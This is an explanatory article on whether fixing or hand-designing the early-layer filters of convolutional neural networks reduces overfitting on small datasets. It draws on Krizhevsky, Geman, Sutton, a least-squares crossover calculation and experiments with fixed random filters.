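# Built-in feature detectors in neural networks, and whether fixing early layers reduces overfitting on small datasets

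## Feature detectors, early layers and overfitting

A feature detector is a unit in a neural network that responds strongly when a particular pattern, such as an edge at one angle, is present in its input. Networks that classify images or sounds contain hundreds or thousands of these detectors, arranged in layers. Units in the early layers, which are nearest the input, each respond to a small patch of the image or a short stretch of sound. After training, most of them detect simple patterns such as edges, stripes or spots of colour. Engineers normally start with random numbers and let training find these detectors. Since the result is so predictable, they could instead specify the detectors beforehand and train only the layers above. Researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s about whether such built-in structure helps when examples are scarce, and what the network loses in exchange.

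### One filter at work

Most image networks detect patterns by convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. A convolutional layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. Then it moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats this.

Take a filter of three rows and three columns in which every row reads −1, 0, 1. It subtracts the left column of a patch from the right column, so it measures how much brighter the patch gets from left to right. Now take a strip of image three pixels high and six wide, dark on the left and bright on the right, where every row reads 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9. The filter fits over the strip in four positions:

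| Columns under the filter | Pixel values in each row | Right minus left, per row | Total over three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 1, 9 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 9, 9 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 |

The total is zero over flat regions and large where the brightness jumps. Swapping dark and bright turns the 24s into −24s. If the edge is horizontal instead, every total is zero because the left and right columns match. This filter detects only vertical edges, so a convolutional layer has a set of filters, each producing its own grid of responses (a "feature map"). Many networks then replace negative totals with zero, so they need a second filter with the signs reversed to detect the bright-to-dark edge.

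This arrangement uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas connecting each of the strip's 18 pixels separately to each of the four outputs would take 72.

Normally, the nine weights are learned through training. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates this kind of learning with a smaller filter. It applies a two-weight edge filter, 1 and −1, to a black-and-white image of six pixels by eight. It then starts a second filter from random weights and corrects it ten times, using only the image and the first filter's responses. The second filter ends up at 1.04 and −0.93, so training can find an edge detector without anyone describing an edge. This task is easier than training a real classifier, because the training signal gives the correct response at all 42 positions. A real classifier gets one label per image, and that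 label has to guide every filter in every layer.

An edge detector is easy to design by hand, as a difference between neighbouring pixels. But the same chapter acknowledges that with larger filters and several layers, it may be impossible for a person to specify what each filter should do. This is why proposals for built-in detectors mostly concern the early layers.

### How later layers use the first

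The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's feature maps rather than to the pixels. With 3×3 filters throughout, a unit in the second layer depends on a 5×5 patch of the image and a unit in the third on a 7×7 patch. Deeper units can also detect more complex patterns. A unit that adds up vertical-edge responses from three positions stacked one above another will respond best to a longer vertical line, and a unit that combines a vertical edge with a horizontal one beside it will detect corners.

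Something close to this happens in practice. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the first 1,056 units of a Google image classifier into families by what they detect. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are striped patterns under a bell-shaped window that detect edges of one orientation and width. Some second-layer units combine Gabor filters of similar orientation with sign-reversed versions of them, and so respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark or exactly where it falls. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and others detect corners and tiny curves built from short Gabor segments. The fourth layer has circle, triangle and simple eye detectors. The fifth has units that detect boundaries between objects by combining several cues, including changes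 in colour and in the fineness of texture. The general progression is clear, although the families are the researchers' working categories and they spent only a few minutes on many of the units.

### What training puts in the first layer

The best-known picture of a trained first layer comes from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet object-recognition competition and turned computer vision towards learned features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows all 96 of its first-layer filters, each covering 11×11 pixels in three colour channels. They contain stripes of various widths and angles, along with coloured blobs. The network ran on two processors with few connections between them. In every training run, regardless of the random starting weights, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to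 colour and those on the other largely specific to it.

Other networks also learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these features appear across different photographic datasets and training objectives, including objectives that use no labels. They are so common that researchers who get anything else from natural images suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

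If the first layer comes out much the same whatever the task, then the particular training set can have contributed little to it, and a designer could supply it in advance. But first layers with the same kind of filter can still differ in their mix of angles, widths and colours, and that mix may matter. The networks in question also learned from large collections of everyday photographs, so their first layers are weak evidence about the best filters for X-rays or microscope slides. They also don't show that a network with only a few hundred images would find good filters by itself, though if it would not, that is a reason to supply them.

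In the Google classifier, Olah and colleagues found that the learned first-layer filters were "messy" compared with those of other models. They guessed that the training signal had barely reached that layer.

Building in feature detectors is an old idea. Around 1970 Kunihiko Fukushima proposed a model of visual feature extraction in which, as he noted in 1975, the connections between neurons were fixed. More recent authors tend to give a later date. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) credits Fukushima with using predefined filters in 1980, which is only partly right. The network described in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) learned its feature detectors from repeated exposure to unlabelled patterns. Its fixed connections pooled the detecting cells' responses over neighbouring positions, so that a small shift of the pattern made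 no difference. The detecting cells' initial weights gave each group a very weak preference for its own orientation, and learning then adjusted those weights.

Linse and colleagues themselves went further and wrote down 16 small edge filters, partly because trained networks so often contain rough versions of them.

### Overfitting and small datasets

A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. If all the wolf photographs in a training set happen to have snow in them, a network can reach a perfect training score by detecting snow, and will then fail on a wolf in a forest. The generalisation gap, which measures overfitting, is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on new data from the same source. A network that classifies 99% of its training images correctly and 70% of new ones has a gap of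 29 percentage points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes the classical expectation that more complex models or fewer examples lower the training error and widen the gap.

A network too rigid to fit even its training data performs poorly on both training and new data, so the gap between the two results is small. A narrower gap is therefore an improvement only if performance on new data doesn't fall.

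Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others when many fit the training examples equally well. Convolution is one example. Krizhevsky and colleagues defended it by saying that it makes "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", namely that nearby pixels depend on each other and that image statistics are much the same everywhere in the frame. Built-in filters add an assumption about which local patterns matter.

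In end-to-end training, every layer starts from random weights and all layers learn the task together. The alternative is to fix (or freeze) some layers, so that their weights do not change while the rest of the network trains. The fixed weights may come from a formula or a designer, in which case the filters are built-in, or from another network already trained on a larger dataset.

"Small" here means tens to a few thousand labelled examples. Two typical collections used by Linse and colleagues are a set of 2,040 training photographs of 102 kinds of flower and a set with 20 training images for each of 101 object categories. ImageNet's competition set, by comparison, has about 1.2 million images. Usage has changed since 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues called datasets of tens of thousands of images relatively small.

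Even with 1.2 million training images, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet overfitted considerably until they took measures against it, including training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and randomly switching off half the units in two of the upper layers. The network had 60 million parameters. They estimated that choosing among 1,000 classes supplies about 10 bits of constraint per image, which is about 12 million bits for the whole training set. At the same rate, 2,000 images would supply about 20,000 bits, several hundred times less.

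### The argument for building detectors in

The case for built-in detectors bundles together three claims that can be true or false independently.

One argument is that a network with fewer weights to learn has fewer ways to fit accidents in the data, and so overfits less. This is weaker than it sounds when the fixed layer holds few of the weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each, or 34,848 in all, which is about one in 1,700 of the network's total. Fixing that layer leaves nearly all the weights free to overfit. The argument is stronger where the fixed part makes up a larger share of the network, or where errors in the early weights do disproportionate harm, which is possible because all later layers depend on them.

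Another argument is that fixing the early filters gives the later layers stable inputs. During end-to-end training, the later layers have to work with responses that keep changing as the early filters change. If the early filters are fixed, the few labels available can be used to learn harder patterns, such as the shape of a petal or a wing.

The last argument is that edges matter in nearly all images and people already know how to detect them, so using scarce examples to relearn this is wasteful. If this knowledge is what helps, fixed edge filters should help more than fixed random filters, whereas the two should help about equally if the benefit comes only from having fewer weights to train.

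Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) made the general argument for built-in structure in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They argued that if a learner assumes almost nothing, its error has high variance, meaning that it depends heavily on which examples the learner receives, and only a very large training set can fix this. Faster hardware does not help, because it does not supply more examples. For a task like reading any handwritten character, in any style, size or lighting, they thought that a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". The examples will never cover all possible images, so the machine has to extrapolate, and a general-purpose learner does so more or less arbitrarily. They proposed "to prewire the important generalizations".

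They added the condition that the built-in bias must be harmless for the problem, meaning that the solutions still open to the learner must include the right one or one close to it.

Geman and colleagues also tested methods of recognising handwritten numerals in black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. One was nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new image by looking at the most similar training images. When similarity meant the number of matching pixels, the method's best result was almost identical to that of a trained neural network. They then changed only the measure of similarity, to one based on how far one numeral must bend to match the other, ignoring shifts in position. Performance improved significantly. Because the learning rule stayed the same, this is fairly clean evidence for building in the right knowledge. It is not evidence about early layers in particular, because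 a tolerance for bending and shifting is richer knowledge than a set of edge filters and much closer to solving the task.

### The argument against

A designer's guess can discard information that the task needs. The edge filter above gives zero for both a patch of 1s and a patch of 9s. If every filter in a fixed first layer has weights that sum to zero, as those of Linse and colleagues do, then the layer gives the same output inside a uniformly dark region as inside a uniformly bright one, and training the later layers cannot recover the difference. This may not matter for recognising shapes, but it could be serious for judging the shade of a skin lesion. Geman and colleagues recognised the problem, and noted that a machine with a perfectly invariant representation of objects could not tell an upright object from an upside-down one.

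The broader objection comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build in what they know, which helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. Eventually a more general method that relies on search or learning, and on far more computation, overtakes their approach. Sutton writes that early methods treated vision as a search for edges or other hand-designed features, but "today all this is discarded", and only convolution and certain invariances are still built in.

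AlexNet, which learned all its filters, is the obvious example of learned features outperforming designed ones. Its nearest rival in 2012 relied on designed features and left the right answer out of its top five guesses on 26.2% of the test images, compared with 15.3% for the winning entry, an average of several networks. Looking back a few years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded, much as Sutton did, that learning beats programming for complicated tasks when there is enough computation and data. But they had also written in the original paper that a model needs plenty of prior knowledge to make up for the data it lacks. AlexNet's first layer learned edge detectors like those vision researchers used to design, but it had 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn them from.

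Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, and work on a small dataset may never get past that stage. His argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but cheaper chips don't give a clinic with 500 labelled scans any more of them. The clinic can, however, reuse early layers from a network trained on a million photographs, so learned features can help on small datasets too. If the alternative to fixed early layers is training the whole network on the small dataset alone, the disagreement is about the crossover size, the number of training examples above which learned early layers beat fixed ones. Neither Sutton nor Geman and colleagues give a figure for it, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for flowers, scans and speech.

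## How fixing a layer changes the error

For linear regression, the crossover size has an exact formula. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training examples. Linear regression is much simpler than an image network, but it shows both effects of fixing a layer, which leaves less to learn from the data but also loses some of the signal.

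### An exact calculation

Suppose each example has p inputs, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance s, and the learner trains on n examples. No learner can predict the noise, so the useful measure is the excess error, which is the average squared error on new examples minus s.

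If the learner estimates all p weights, noise in the training outputs throws each estimate off a little. With plenty of examples, each weight adds about s/n to the excess error. The exact figure is higher, because in a limited sample some inputs rise and fall together by chance and the learner cannot fully separate their effects. For Gaussian inputs the total is:

Excess error with all weights learned = s·p / (n − p − 1)

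Now put a fixed layer in front that passes on only k of the inputs, so that the learner has k weights to estimate. Let B be the variance that the dropped inputs contributed to the output. B does damage twice. It adds directly to the error, since no amount of data can restore what the fixed layer has thrown away. It also acts as extra noise during training, raising the noise variance from s to s + B:

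Excess error with a fixed layer = B + (s + B)·k / (n − k − 1)

Both formulas follow from a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which extends a 1983 result by Breiman and Freedman. The formulas hold when there are at least two more examples than learned weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives a large-sample version of the same calculation and calls the extra-noise term "misspecification variance".

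Take 50 inputs, a fixed layer that keeps 10 of them, a noise variance of 1 and a B of 0.2:

| Training examples | Excess error, all 50 weights learned | Excess error, fixed layer and 10 weights learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| 251 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

With 100 training examples, fixing the layer removes two-thirds of the excess error. With 1,000, fixing it leaves four times as much excess error as learning every layer, because the network's error cannot fall below 0.2 when the layer is fixed.

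Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover size:

n = p + 1 + (p − k)·s/B

In this example the crossover comes at 451 examples if B is 0.1, 251 if B is 0.2, 131 if B is 0.5 and 91 if B is 1. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving B, so a fixed layer should remain useful up to larger dataset sizes when the labels are noisy and its filters suit the task. If B is zero, the fixed layer always has the lower error, which is the harmless bias that Geman and colleagues asked for.

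At the crossover, the average signal in each dropped input, B/(p − k), equals the error from learning one more weight, s/(n − p − 1). Beyond that point, the signal in the dropped inputs is greater than the error that learning their weights would add.

The generalisation gap would be a poor guide to which learner predicts better here. With 1,000 examples, the learner with the fixed layer has an average squared error of about 1.19 on its training data and 1.21 on new data, noise included, so its gap is 0.02. The learner that estimates everything has errors of 0.95 and 1.05, so it predicts new data better even though it overfits more, with a gap of 0.10.

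### More weights than examples

Neural networks usually have more weights than training examples, so these two formulas don't apply to them. Least squares then has many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues studied the one with the smallest weights. As the number of learned weights approaches the number of examples, the expected error grows without limit. The error falls again as the number of weights increases beyond that point, so learning very many weights can be better than learning a moderate number.

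This makes the choice of fixed features more important. One of their examples has 100 inputs, 40 training examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. By their formulas, learning all 100 weights gives an excess error of 0.63. Keeping ten inputs at random gives 1.22 on average, which is worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. If a few inputs carry most of the signal, with the tenth most important carrying a hundredth as much as the first, keeping the best ten gives 0.08. A fixed layer with the wrong features can therefore be much worse than no fixed layer, even on a small dataset.

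Plain least squares has no other protection against overfitting, so using it as the test case overstates the benefit of fixing a layer. Engineers usually penalise large weights in some way, and Belkin and colleagues note that the best such penalty removes the peak in the error. Fixing a layer helps less when the learner already has this protection.

A similar trade-off appears in networks with a hidden layer. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) assumed that such a network, with some hidden units mattering more than others, had generated the data, and asked how well the best possible learner could reconstruct the network from n noisy examples. The error is on the order of d/n for each hidden feature the learner has recovered, where d is the number of inputs, plus the signal in the features it has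 missed. Features become learnable one at a time as the dataset grows, starting with the most important, and no method can recover a feature from a dataset smaller than that feature's threshold. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), a network trained by a noisy form of gradient descent also began to learn features abruptly at a critical dataset size. A designer may therefore be able to specify a weak feature that no method could learn from a small dataset.

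Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks on such data. With 200 inputs, 100 true features and 40,000 examples, a narrower network beat one with the full 100 hidden units, because the wider one fitted noise where it could not find features.

Nguyen and Barbier's results for two hidden layers bear most directly on early layers. Nothing is learnable until the number of examples is comparable to the number of first-layer weights, and after that the first layer's size determines the error up to a constant factor. This suggests that supplying the first layer could help a lot, although they did not calculate that case. Their derivation is heuristic. It agrees with simulations, but those started from the true values of the learnable features, so they do not test whether training would find those features. The derivation also assumes Gaussian inputs and a first layer with a separate weight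 for every input, whereas the first layer of a convolutional network has far fewer weights.

### How little the first layer contains

*Wide Residual Networks* (2016) describes WRN-16-8, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, most of them eight times as wide as in the design it modifies. Its first layer has 16 filters of 3×3 pixels in three colour channels, or 432 weights out of about 11 million in the whole network. Freezing that layer removes about one weight in 25,000 from training, an even smaller share than in AlexNet. The first five layers together hold only about 4% of the weights, while the last of the network's three main groups of layers holds about three-quarters.

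A plain count may understate the importance of early weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper bound on the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that a network could label in every possible way. In this bound, a weight counts once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so a first-layer weight in a 16-layer network counts 16 times. The 432 first-layer weights then count as about 7,000, which is still tiny next to 11 million. The bound is for networks without shared weights, so it applies only roughly to convolutional networks.

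The early filters also have far more data to learn from than the number of labels suggests. A 3×3 filter fits inside a 32×32 image at 30×30 = 900 positions, so 2,000 training images supply 1.8 million patches for setting 432 weights. These patches overlap and many look alike, so they provide much less information than 1.8 million independent examples would. They are also unlabeled, so they show what images look like close up but not which local patterns help to tell the classes apart. That information comes only from the 2,000 image labels.

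In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested how much a network can learn from a single picture. They trained a version of AlexNet, without labels, on about 1.3 million crops of one large photograph, varying the size, angle and colours. Then they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With one of their three training methods, the first layer's features gave 20.4% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for ordinary training on all 1.28 million labelled images and 11.6% for random filters. At the fifth layer, the features learned from the single photograph gave only 16.0%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training.

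The varied crops were essential. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32 photographs in ten classes, first-layer features from one image without this variation scored 57.9%, about the same as random filters. Varying only the scale raised the score to 67.9%.

This result weakens the case for built-in filters in one way, because even a small dataset should contain enough patches to learn edge detectors from, at least with a suitable training method. But it also makes built-in filters seem less risky, because if a layer can be learned from one photograph, a person can probably specify it by hand.

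Small image patches vary mostly in a few directions, which helps to explain why so little data is enough. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) sampled 10 million 3×3 patches from CIFAR-10. Each colour patch is a point in 27-dimensional space, but 3 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Whole images, with 3,072 numbers each, needed more than 100 directions to account for the same share. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so much of the variance in patches presumably comes from overall brightness and colour. The directions with the most variance are not always the most useful, though. For example, an edge filter whose weights sum to zero ignores overall brightness and uses the remaining variation.

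### Limiting what the network can compute

Freezing the first layer removes few trainable weights, and those weights had plenty of image patches to learn from. If freezing reduces overfitting, it probably does so by limiting which rules for turning an image into a label the whole network can learn. Suppose the photographs of one flower in a small training set happen to be brighter than the others. A network that learns its first-layer filters can use brightness to identify that flower, but fixed edge filters whose weights sum to zero pass on little information about brightness, however many weights the later layers have.

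A fixed layer substantially limits which rules the network can learn only if its filters all miss some of the same information in the image. The first layer of WRN-16-8 turns an image of 3,072 numbers into 16,384 outputs, which is more than enough room to preserve everything in the image. If a fixed layer preserves everything, the later layers can in principle undo it. The fixed layer then excludes very few rules, though it may still affect which ones training finds first.

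Liang and colleagues showed that convolution already imposes a limit of this kind in two-layer networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot settle where the training error curves too sharply for its step size. They proved that this restricts the size of the network's weights, most tightly for filters that respond to many patches. If the patches are bunched together, so that no filter can single one out, the network has trouble memorising individual images. But they also proved that if each training image contains a distinctive patch found nowhere else, the network can fit any labels without violating the restriction.

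CIFAR-10's patches are bunched. When Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, a convolutional network's training error stopped falling near the noise level, while a fully connected network of the same width went on to fit the noise. The convolutional network had learned all its filters, so an ordinary convolutional network already has some of the protection that fixed filters are meant to provide. Fixed filters must add to this protection to reduce overfitting further. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) reviews other theoretical bounds that are tighter when weights stay close to values chosen in advance, as frozen weights do.

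### What it would mean to free capacity

The idea that fixed early filters free a network's capacity for harder patterns is difficult to test because nobody can measure how much capacity a network uses to detect edges. It becomes testable if we say that a fixed layer frees capacity when the network reaches the same accuracy on new data with fewer trained layers or parameters, or higher accuracy with the same number.

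Fixing a layer has to reduce the number of trained weights needed in other layers too. If WRN-16-8 does equally well with its first layer frozen, this only shows that those 432 weights did not need training on that dataset. It would be more convincing if the network could then lose one of its later layers and still do as well. Comparing networks with equal numbers of trained layers has a different weakness, because adding a fixed layer makes the network deeper. Fixed random filters are again a useful comparison, since they add the same depth.

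In the least-squares example, fixing the layer helps with 100 examples, where training 10 weights works better than training 50, but it doesn't help with 1,000 examples.

### What fixed features cost in theory

Everything so far depends on B, the signal that the fixed features miss. For a real task, its size has to be measured by experiment, but there are theorems about how large it can get.

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared two ways of building a function of d inputs from m simple pieces. In the first, the pieces are S-shaped units whose direction, position and steepness can all adapt to the target function. In the second, the pieces are fixed in advance and only their multipliers can adapt. Barron assumed that the target does not oscillate too much, which he expressed as a limit on the average size of its frequencies,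 weighted by their strength.

Under that assumption, m adaptable units can reduce the squared error to the order of 1/m, regardless of the number of inputs, d. For any m fixed pieces, some target in the same class leaves a squared error of at least the order of (1/m)^(2/d). This is because a function of many inputs can vary in a huge number of directions, and a fixed set of pieces will miss most of them. Adaptable units only have to match the directions in which the target varies.

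The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many adaptable units. With fixed pieces, by Barron's worst-case rate, it takes 10^(d/2) times as many, which is 100,000 times for ten inputs and about 30 trillion times for the 27 numbers in a colour patch. Three directions hold 90% of the variance in patches. If patches varied only in those three, the factor would be about 32, but the other 24 directions hold the remaining 10%, which may well include fine edges. Still, this is a reason to expect that fixing the first layer raises the error much less than fixing a layer whose units see large parts of the image.

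Barron's comparison leaves out several things that matter for small datasets. It covers how well the best units could do, but he knew of no fast method guaranteed to find them. He also cites a related result that estimating m adaptable units from n examples adds an error of the order of (m·d/n)·log n. Each fixed piece has only one multiplier to estimate, so by the logic of the least-squares calculation, fixed pieces need much less data. His fixed pieces also feed straight into a weighted sum. In a hybrid network, trained layers on top of a fixed first stage can combine the fixed responses into new features, so Barron's lower bound does not apply directly.

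Later work compares the computation that learned and fixed features require, but until recently the proofs held only for particular distributions of inputs. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removed that restriction. The inputs are strings of bits, divided into b blocks of b² bits each. Each block has its own combination of bit values, such as the third bit on and the eighth off, which the learner does not know. The label is positive if at least one block contains its combination. Barzilai proved that a two-layer network can learn any rule of this form to a chosen accuracy, whatever the distribution of inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the exponent of the training time grows as b^(2/3). A linear classifier on fixed features needs a number of features whose exponent grows at least as fast as b, so for large b that number far exceeds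 the network's training time.

The theorem assumes that every training label is correct and that the network's hidden units are already grouped to match the blocks, which is a form of built-in knowledge. The fixed features also have to work for every rule in the class, whereas a designer who knew the right combinations could use only b features, one per block. The training method changes the hidden layer in a single noisy step, then freezes it and trains only the output, so the learned features get their whole advantage from one update on one batch of data.

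Barron and Barzilai both consider the worst target in a large class, whereas someone with a particular dataset needs features for one task. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) presents a model in which learning better features can make the error fall at a faster rate as training time and computation increase, but only for tasks that are hard to express with the network's initial features. Edge filters may well make a task easy to express if its classes differ in shape, but they are less likely to if the classes differ mainly in colour or brightness.

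## Random filters compared with designed filters

Comparing designed filters with fixed random ones tests whether designed filters help because they detect edges. In early experiments, the random filters did almost as well, which suggested that the architecture around a filter can matter more than the filter's values.

### Thirty images per category

Caltech-101 is a collection of web photographs in 101 object categories. Researchers often train on 30 images from each category, about 3,000 in all. In a July 2009 talk, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun used this dataset to show that convolutional networks trained only on labelled images did badly when labels were few.

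Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, including LeCun, made a systematic comparison on the same images in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). They built networks with one or two stages, each starting with a set of 9×9 filters followed by up to three further steps. Rectification replaces each response with its absolute value. Normalisation subtracts the average response in the surrounding area and divides by how much the responses there vary, so a faint edge in a dim area counts about as much as a sharp one elsewhere. Pooling averages the results over a small neighbourhood. A simple classifier then learned to name the object from the pooled responses.

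With all three steps in place, the networks classified these shares of new images correctly:

| Filters | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed | 53.3% | 62.9% |
| Gabor, fixed | 52.3% | not comparable |
| Learned without labels, then fixed | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Random at first, then trained with labels | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| Learned without labels, then trained with labels | 54.2% | 65.5% |

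The designed Gabor filters did slightly worse than random ones. The one-stage results were all within three points of each other, while adding a second stage gained about ten points however the filters were chosen.

The steps after the filters mattered far more. Without normalisation, the accuracy of the two-stage network with fixed random filters dropped from 62.9% to 33.7%, and without rectification as well it dropped to 8.8%. Averaging explains much of the drop, because an edge filter's responses to dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges have opposite signs and cancel out when pooled without rectification. Training the filters added about 21 points without either step, bringing accuracy to 29.7%, but only about 2 points with both steps.

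The group also varied the number of training images on NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. Fixed random filters did surprisingly well when examples were very scarce, but trained filters were clearly better when there were many. The least-squares calculation predicts this crossover, although here the fixed filters contain no knowledge of images. With the full training set, the trained network had an error of 5.6%.

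Learning filters without labels also helped less than the group had hoped. In a follow-up written in 2011, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) noted that recent results showed it improved little on training with labels alone, provided the network had suitable nonlinear steps.

### Why a random filter can detect stripes

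In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) explained how a filter that looks like noise can produce a useful feature detector. They analysed a unit that applies one filter at every position in a patch, squares the responses and adds them up.

Any filter is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and angles, each with its own strength, and so is any image patch. Convolution multiplies each pattern in the patch by the filter's strength for that pattern. Squaring and adding then gives, apart from a constant factor:

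Unit's output = sum over patterns of (strength in filter)² × (strength in patch)²

Suppose a random filter has strength 3 for stripes of one width and angle, 2 for stripes of another, and less for the rest. For patches of the same overall strength, one made only of the first pattern gives an output of 9, one made only of the second gives 4, and a mixture of the two gives something in between. The unit therefore responds most to plain stripes at the width and angle strongest in its filter. Moving the stripes sideways changes where the responses are positive or negative, but not the sum of their squares. The unit behaves like a rough Gabor detector that tolerates small shifts.

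The result is exact if the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch. For ordinary convolution, Saxe and colleagues proved that stripes are close to the best possible input, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a patch n pixels wide. The filter must not respond most strongly to uniform brightness, because the unit would then respond most strongly to a blank patch.

The theorem gives the best input for a unit, but not how much weaker the unit's response to other inputs is. The random filter in the example still produces almost half its maximum output for the wrong stripes. A designer can choose a more selective filter and spread a set of filters evenly over the useful widths and angles instead of relying on chance.

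To test whether convolution explains the success of random filters, Saxe and colleagues removed it from 11 architectures by using a different random filter at each position. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale NORB images and 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10. Even without convolution, the random networks beat a classifier working directly on the pixels, so convolution accounts for only part of their success.

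Saxe and colleagues found that training the filters improved every architecture they tried. The best trained network reached 59.5% on greyscale CIFAR-10, against 53.2% for the best random one. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with a better choice of filter size, spacing and pooling area. The architectures that did well with random filters also tended to do well after training, so the researchers could search for good designs quickly by testing them with random filters. On the NORB images, testing a candidate took 0.1 hours with random filters and 3.6 hours with training.

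On the full NORB task, a network with random filters scored 95.2%, slightly more than the 94.4% of Jarrett and colleagues' trained network. The architectures differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the filters alone. A network with learned filters and an architecture closer to the random network's scored 96.1%, although it had 16 feature maps and the random network had 48. The number of features can have a large effect, and *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) found that it may matter more than the learning algorithm or the depth of the model. NORB is also unusual for a large dataset, because its 24,300 training images show only 25 toys, from many angles and under different lighting.

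### Mixing random filters

In these experiments, a fixed random filter stayed random. Many newer networks follow their filters with a 1×1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of the feature maps at each position. If the network learns those weights, it can combine random filters into almost any others.

If two random filters have weights (3, 1) and (1, 2), then 0.6 times the first minus 0.8 times the second is (1, −1), the edge filter that the network in Dive into Deep Learning's example had to learn. A network can do the same arithmetic on the filters' responses. On neighbouring pixels of 5 and 2, the random filters give 17 and 9, and 0.6 × 17 − 0.8 × 9 = 3, which is the difference between the pixels.

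A 3×3 filter on a greyscale image has nine weights, so nine random filters can be combined to build any other, because random filters are almost never exact combinations of each other. The number of random filters needed equals the number of weights, which rises to 27 for a 3×3 filter on three colour channels and 144 for one covering 16 feature maps deeper in a network. Freezing the random filters therefore doesn't limit which filters the network can build, as long as there are enough random filters and the mixing step directly follows them.

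Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze every filter larger than 1×1 in the network at its random starting values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, four standard networks with a 1×1 convolution after their larger filters lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. Networks without that convolution lost at least 16 points.

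They then added a mixing step to networks that lacked one and varied the number of random filters. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network gave these results:

| Random filters per output map | Accuracy, filters frozen | Accuracy, filters trained |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing step | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| 64 | 72.5% | 71.9% |

A network with frozen random filters can be about as accurate as an ordinary network if it has enough filters to mix. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network with 128 frozen filters per output map scored 91.89%, compared with 91.60% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 61.31% and 60.84%. Each figure is an average over four runs, and the CIFAR-100 difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

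Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that frozen random filters prevent overfitting by limiting which filters the network can form. This is doubtful, because a layer with 16 input maps, 16 output maps and 128 random filters per output map has 2,048 random filters, far more than the 144 needed to form any filter. Its mixing step also has 32,768 weights to train, compared with 2,304 in an ordinary layer. If freezing reduces overfitting here, it must do so by changing which solutions training tends to find, not by excluding any. Gavrikov and Keuper base their conclusion on validation accuracy and the greater variety of the combined filters, not on a measured generalisation gap.

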